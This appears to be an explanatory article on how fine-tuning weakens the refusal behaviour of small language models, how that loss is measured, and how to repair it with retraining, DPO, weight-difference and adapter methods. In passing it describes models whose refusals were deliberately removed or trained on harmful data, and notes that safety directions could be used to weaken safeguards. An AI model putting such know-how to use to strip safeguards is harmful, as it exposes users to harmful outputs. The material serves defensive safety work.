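Some fine-tuned models lose the ability to write ordinary answers, which can make them look dangerous. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes models trained on ARC, a set of school science questions where the right answer is a single letter. After this training, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B.

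But the models often applied the format to harmful requests too, replying with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, the judge model, labelled many of these replies unsafe. A reply of "C" to a request for a burglary guide isn't a refusal, but it gives no useful information about burglary.

The paper recommends reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, alongside safety scores. High perplexity is a sign that the answers may be garbled. A developer with a few hundred answers can also read some of them and give incoherent ones their own label, as Cao and colleagues did. For a model that will only answer multiple-choice questions, the paper suggests rewriting the harmful requests in that format, because a model that can't write a harmful guide might still pick the harmful option.

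Even when answers are coherent, the result depends on what the judge measures. The same paper compared Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, with SORRY-Bench's own judge, which checks for compliance. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, harmful content fell between the first and fifth passes over the data while compliance rose overall. Both results could be right, because an answer can comply with a request without being harmful. When Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for insults to use on a relative, it rambled about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted this as compliance, though a toxicity classifier scored the text at only 0.04 out of 1.

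The choice of test prompts can change the conclusion too. After training on GSM8K's math problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than its parent model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on a set of clearly harmful requests from BeaverTails. A developer should therefore choose the prompts and the judge before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to pick a test that the model passes.

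### Popular fine-tuned models in 2024

Tests of published models show how these problems appear outside controlled experiments. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, chose two community versions of each of six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, mainly by monthly downloads on Hugging Face. They gave each model 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and used a classifier to detect hateful text.

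Eight of the 12 community models produced toxic text more often than the models they were fine-tuned from, and four less often. The rate of toxic text was 1.1% for Google's Gemma-2B, 2.4% for a customer-support version and 6.7% for another. A version of Phi-3-mini reached 10.0%, compared with 3.5% for the original. None of the 12 models had published safety test results.

A toxicity test can miss harmful compliance, however, because polite instructions for a crime would pass it. One version of Gemma-2-2B, whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, gave toxic responses only 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the model it was made from.

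Hawkins and colleagues also did their own fine-tuning, using LoRA on the Dolly dataset. Gemma-2B's toxicity rate rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, well above the pretrained version's 5.0%. This is evidence that, at least for toxicity, fine-tuned models don't simply drift back towards their pretrained behaviour.

### Twelve small models in 2026

A newer audit, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), covers refusals directly. It tested eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four derived from Qwen3-1.7B. Few other studies cover models this small.

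The researchers began with 2,688 derivatives on Hugging Face of four popular models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They searched the descriptions for words about fine-tuning and safety, which left 1,298 models. They then used a judge model to check whether each description documented the task, training method, data and safety measures. Only 147 included safety information. From the better-documented models, the researchers picked a varied set by hand and later kept only the Llama and Qwen families.

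This selection suits a study of different kinds of fine-tuning, but it can't show how often public models lose safety. Most derivatives are poorly documented and were unlikely to be selected. The researchers also deliberately included unsafe models, such as one with its refusals removed and one trained on harmful data.

The table shows how each model's scores differ from its parent's, in percentage points. A negative number is worse in both columns.

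| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | |
| Pretrained version, no instruction training | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Conversation, trained on safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Function calling, second version | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Cybersecurity | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Refusals removed | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Function calling, first version | −1.1 | −0.9 |
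| Step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| *Average of eight* | −4.9 | +2.6 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | |
| Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Trained on harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Checking text against safety rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Function calling | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| *Average of four* | +0.7 | −20.1 |

The Llama family's average loss of 4.9 points includes Meta's pretrained model, which never had instruction training and so isn't a fine-tuned copy of the parent. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Much of that comes from the conversation model, and the other six models lost about 1.3 points on average. The conversation model was trained on data from an NVIDIA content-safety dataset, and its description mentions safety, so a developer who relied on descriptions might have considered it one of the safer choices.

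The Qwen models lost no safety on average, but all four refused more harmless prompts than their parent did. A team that tested only harmful requests would have missed the extra refusals.

Some details suggest that the scores are unreliable. The model altered to remove its refusals scored only 1.9 points below its parent, so either the removal mostly failed or the test hardly detects it. Three judge models labelled the answers by majority vote. In a check of 275,966 answers, all three agreed on only 22.4%, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen between two labels by coin toss. Some labels are also visibly wrong. For example, an answer beginning "I'm sorry but I cannot assist" counted as a successful attack.

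The researchers also gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests. This makes the comparison consistent, but it may have made the models refuse more harmless prompts. Even the original Qwen model accepted only 46.4% of them. Developers who use a different prompt could get quite different results. The large changes in the table are probably real, but differences of two or three points are too small to interpret.

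### Retraining the model to refuse

The simplest repair for lost refusals is a short round of safety training. Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% with ten examples, but they didn't check for over-refusal. It is safer to train on equal numbers of refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The developer should also keep the final test prompts out of this training, since a model can learn to refuse those requests without becoming safer in general.

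DPO is an alternative way to restore safeguards. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B unsafe, then compared six ways of restoring them. Four were forms of SFT that train only a small number of parameters, including LoRA, and the others were DPO and ORPO. Their main safety data came from 950 examples in a public preference dataset, covering 19 kinds of harm, and they tested the resulting models on 1,900 harmful questions.

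DPO usually reduced harmful answers the most. It also reduced Llama's average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense, while Gemma's scores barely changed. The paper calls the loss "slight" in its summary and "notable" in its results, so a developer should measure it rather than assume it will be small.

DPO was not the strongest method for models made unsafe through LoRA or QLoRA. This exception matters because LoRA accounts for nearly all the parameter-efficient models that Taraghi and colleagues found on Hugging Face. But the tested models had lost their safeguards through deliberate training on harmful examples, and nobody has shown that the same ranking of methods applies to models that lost theirs by accident.

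Zhang and colleagues think DPO succeeded because it compares two answers. SFT and ORPO train the model to copy the wording of the safe answers, which may generalise less well to new requests. Zhang and colleagues left out RLHF because of its cost, and they didn't measure over-refusal.

Repairing a model that doesn't need it can make the model less safe. Gemma kept its safeguards through most attempts to remove them, but further safety training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made it give more harmful answers. It is best not to give more safety training to a copy that does as well as its parent on all three measures.

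The researchers also made a Llama model unsafe and then repaired it, five times in a row. Its general ability declined modestly over the five rounds, and each repair left more harmful answers than the last. A developer whose first repair fails may therefore do better to start again from the parent model than to keep training the same copy.

### Adding back a safety difference

Another repair needs no training on the damaged model. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, subtract the weights of an unsafe version of a model from those of the safe original. They add part of the difference to the fine-tuned copy:

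repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ × (safe weights − unsafe weights)

RESTA subtracts the unsafe model's weights from the safe model's, multiplies the difference by a strength γ, set to 0.5, and adds the result to the fine-tuned model. Suppose a weight is 0.80 in the safe model, 0.60 in the unsafe one and 0.65 in the fine-tuned one. The difference is 0.20, so the repaired weight is 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.75. The method does this for every weight, and the same set of differences can repair many models fine-tuned from the same parent.

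Bhardwaj and colleagues made an unsafe counterpart of the safe model. In principle they could have used the pretrained model instead, but the difference between it and the safe model would also have contained everything the safe model learned about being helpful. Anyone who repeats their method from the start therefore has to create and guard a dangerous model.

RESTA was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat after the model had been fine-tuned on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on mathematics. On existing sets of harmful questions, RESTA reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models fine-tuned on all parameters. The models kept most of their task performance.

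On the researchers' own test set, CatQA, the rates fell from 33.6% to 12.2% for LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.3% for full-parameter training. The researchers used 100 of CatQA's 550 questions to calculate the safety difference, so the other test sets are better evidence. The LoRA models were less safe than the full-parameter ones, whereas most studies find the reverse. This is another reason to test each copy instead of relying on the training method.

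Safe LoRA can also repair a fine-tuned model, since it corrects an adapter after training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* found mixed results. With Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, the most accurate version with Safe LoRA solved about as many problems as the one without it (67.8% and 68.5%), and harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.2%. When the task was a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 69.9% and harmful answers rose from 3.6% to 6.7%.

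### An adapter from the original model

Han and Takahashi tried to repair the models in their audit with a small adapter, which they call the Safety Direction Adapter. For each layer of the original safety-trained model, they average its internal states on harmful prompts and subtract the average on harmless ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction, v. The adapter then changes a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model by:

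ΔW = λ × v × (vᵀW)

This strengthens the part of the matrix's output along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers set λ to 0.2 for the small models. With that value, if an output has a component of 3 along v and 5 at right angles to it, the first becomes 3.6 and the second stays at 5.

The calculation takes one or two minutes on a single graphics card and needs no unsafe copy of the model. One adapter works for every derivative of the same parent, and a developer can remove it as easily as any other LoRA adapter. Someone could also use these directions to weaken safeguards, so the researchers plan to release them in stages after a misuse review.

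The adapter was compared with RESTA and SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal states while it runs. The scores are averages for the eight Llama models in the audit, and higher is better in every column.

| Version | Safe on harmful prompts | Safe on cyber-misuse prompts | Harmless prompts accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Eight models, unrepaired | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
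| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With the adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

The adapter improved the safety score most, by 8.5 points, but made the models refuse harmless prompts slightly more often. RESTA improved the score by 5.9 points and made these refusals slightly less frequent. Overall, the adapter and RESTA did equally well. SafetyLock also improved safety, but it made the models refuse harmless prompts much more often. None of the three methods restored general ability.

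These results have the same weakness as the audit because they depend on the same judges. When the researchers used a single judge instead of the majority, the adapter's safety gain could disappear or become a loss. They also calculated the direction from 60% of each benchmark and tested it on the other 40%, so the results don't show how well the repair works on other kinds of request.

The adapter was a poor match for the Qwen family because it added caution to a model that already refused too many harmless prompts. Acceptance of those prompts was already well below the parent's 46.4, and the adapter lowered it from 26.3 to 24.4. The safety score rose from 64.7 to 68.2, but it was already above the parent's 64.0.

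The averages also don't show that three of the eight Llama models had lower overall scores with the adapter than without it. Calculating the direction using ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts was a partial remedy for the step-by-step reasoning model, whose acceptance of harmless prompts rose 1.2 points instead of falling 4.8. The same substitution helped the Qwen model trained on harmful data, although its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. The researchers tried it on only these two models.

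Larger models showed a similar trade-off. With a stronger version of the adapter, four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.3 safety points on average and lost 4.4 points of acceptance. Four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B gained 5.6 safety points on average and lost 7.6 points of acceptance.

### Release, repair or discard

Han and Takahashi advise teams with strict safety requirements to test a model with and without a repair before deciding whether to release it. Suppose the hardware shop tests the parent model, its fine-tuned copy and two attempts at repair. The numbers below are invented.

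| Version | Harmful answers (of 330) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) | Customer questions answered correctly (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 33 | 45 | 160 |
| Retrained on refusals alone | 2 | 140 | 151 |
| Retrained on refusals and look-alikes | 12 | 55 | 156 |

The fine-tuned model can do the new task, but it gives three times as many harmful answers as the original model. Retraining it on refusals alone nearly eliminates these answers, but also makes it refuse more than half of the harmless prompts, which would annoy customers who ask about locks and solvents. The last version is the one to release because it keeps almost all of the new skill, and its 12 harmful answers are close enough to the original model's 10 that chance could explain the difference.

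This rule assumes that the parent model was safe enough for the job. If the parent gives too many harmful answers, the shop should not release the copy just because it matches the parent, and should start from another model.

Discarding a small model is often cheaper than repairing it, because a LoRA run on a few thousand examples is quick to repeat. The shop should go back to the parent if:

- general ability has fallen sharply, since safety repairs don't bring it back
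- a repair has failed or caused severe over-refusal
- the model came from someone else and may have had its safeguards removed on purpose

When the shop starts again, it can use a gentler training recipe or change the data. In one promising change, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but had the starting model write the answers. Training on those answers damaged safety far less than training on the originals. This method suits tasks the starting model can already do fairly well, such as answering in a particular format, but it can't teach the model the shop's own prices or stock.

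Input and output filters, which check requests and answers, are useful when the model is acceptable but some risk remains, particularly if the public will use it. If a model gives harmful answers to 3.6% of harmful requests and an output filter catches 80% of those answers, about 0.7% of harmful requests will still get a harmful answer. The real figure may be higher, because a strangely worded request that the model fails to refuse may also produce an answer that the filter misses.

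Filters also produce false alarms, so the shop should test the model and filters together on both harmless and harmful prompts. Filters make most sense when the shop runs the model on its own server. If it publishes the weights, the model has to be safe enough without filters.
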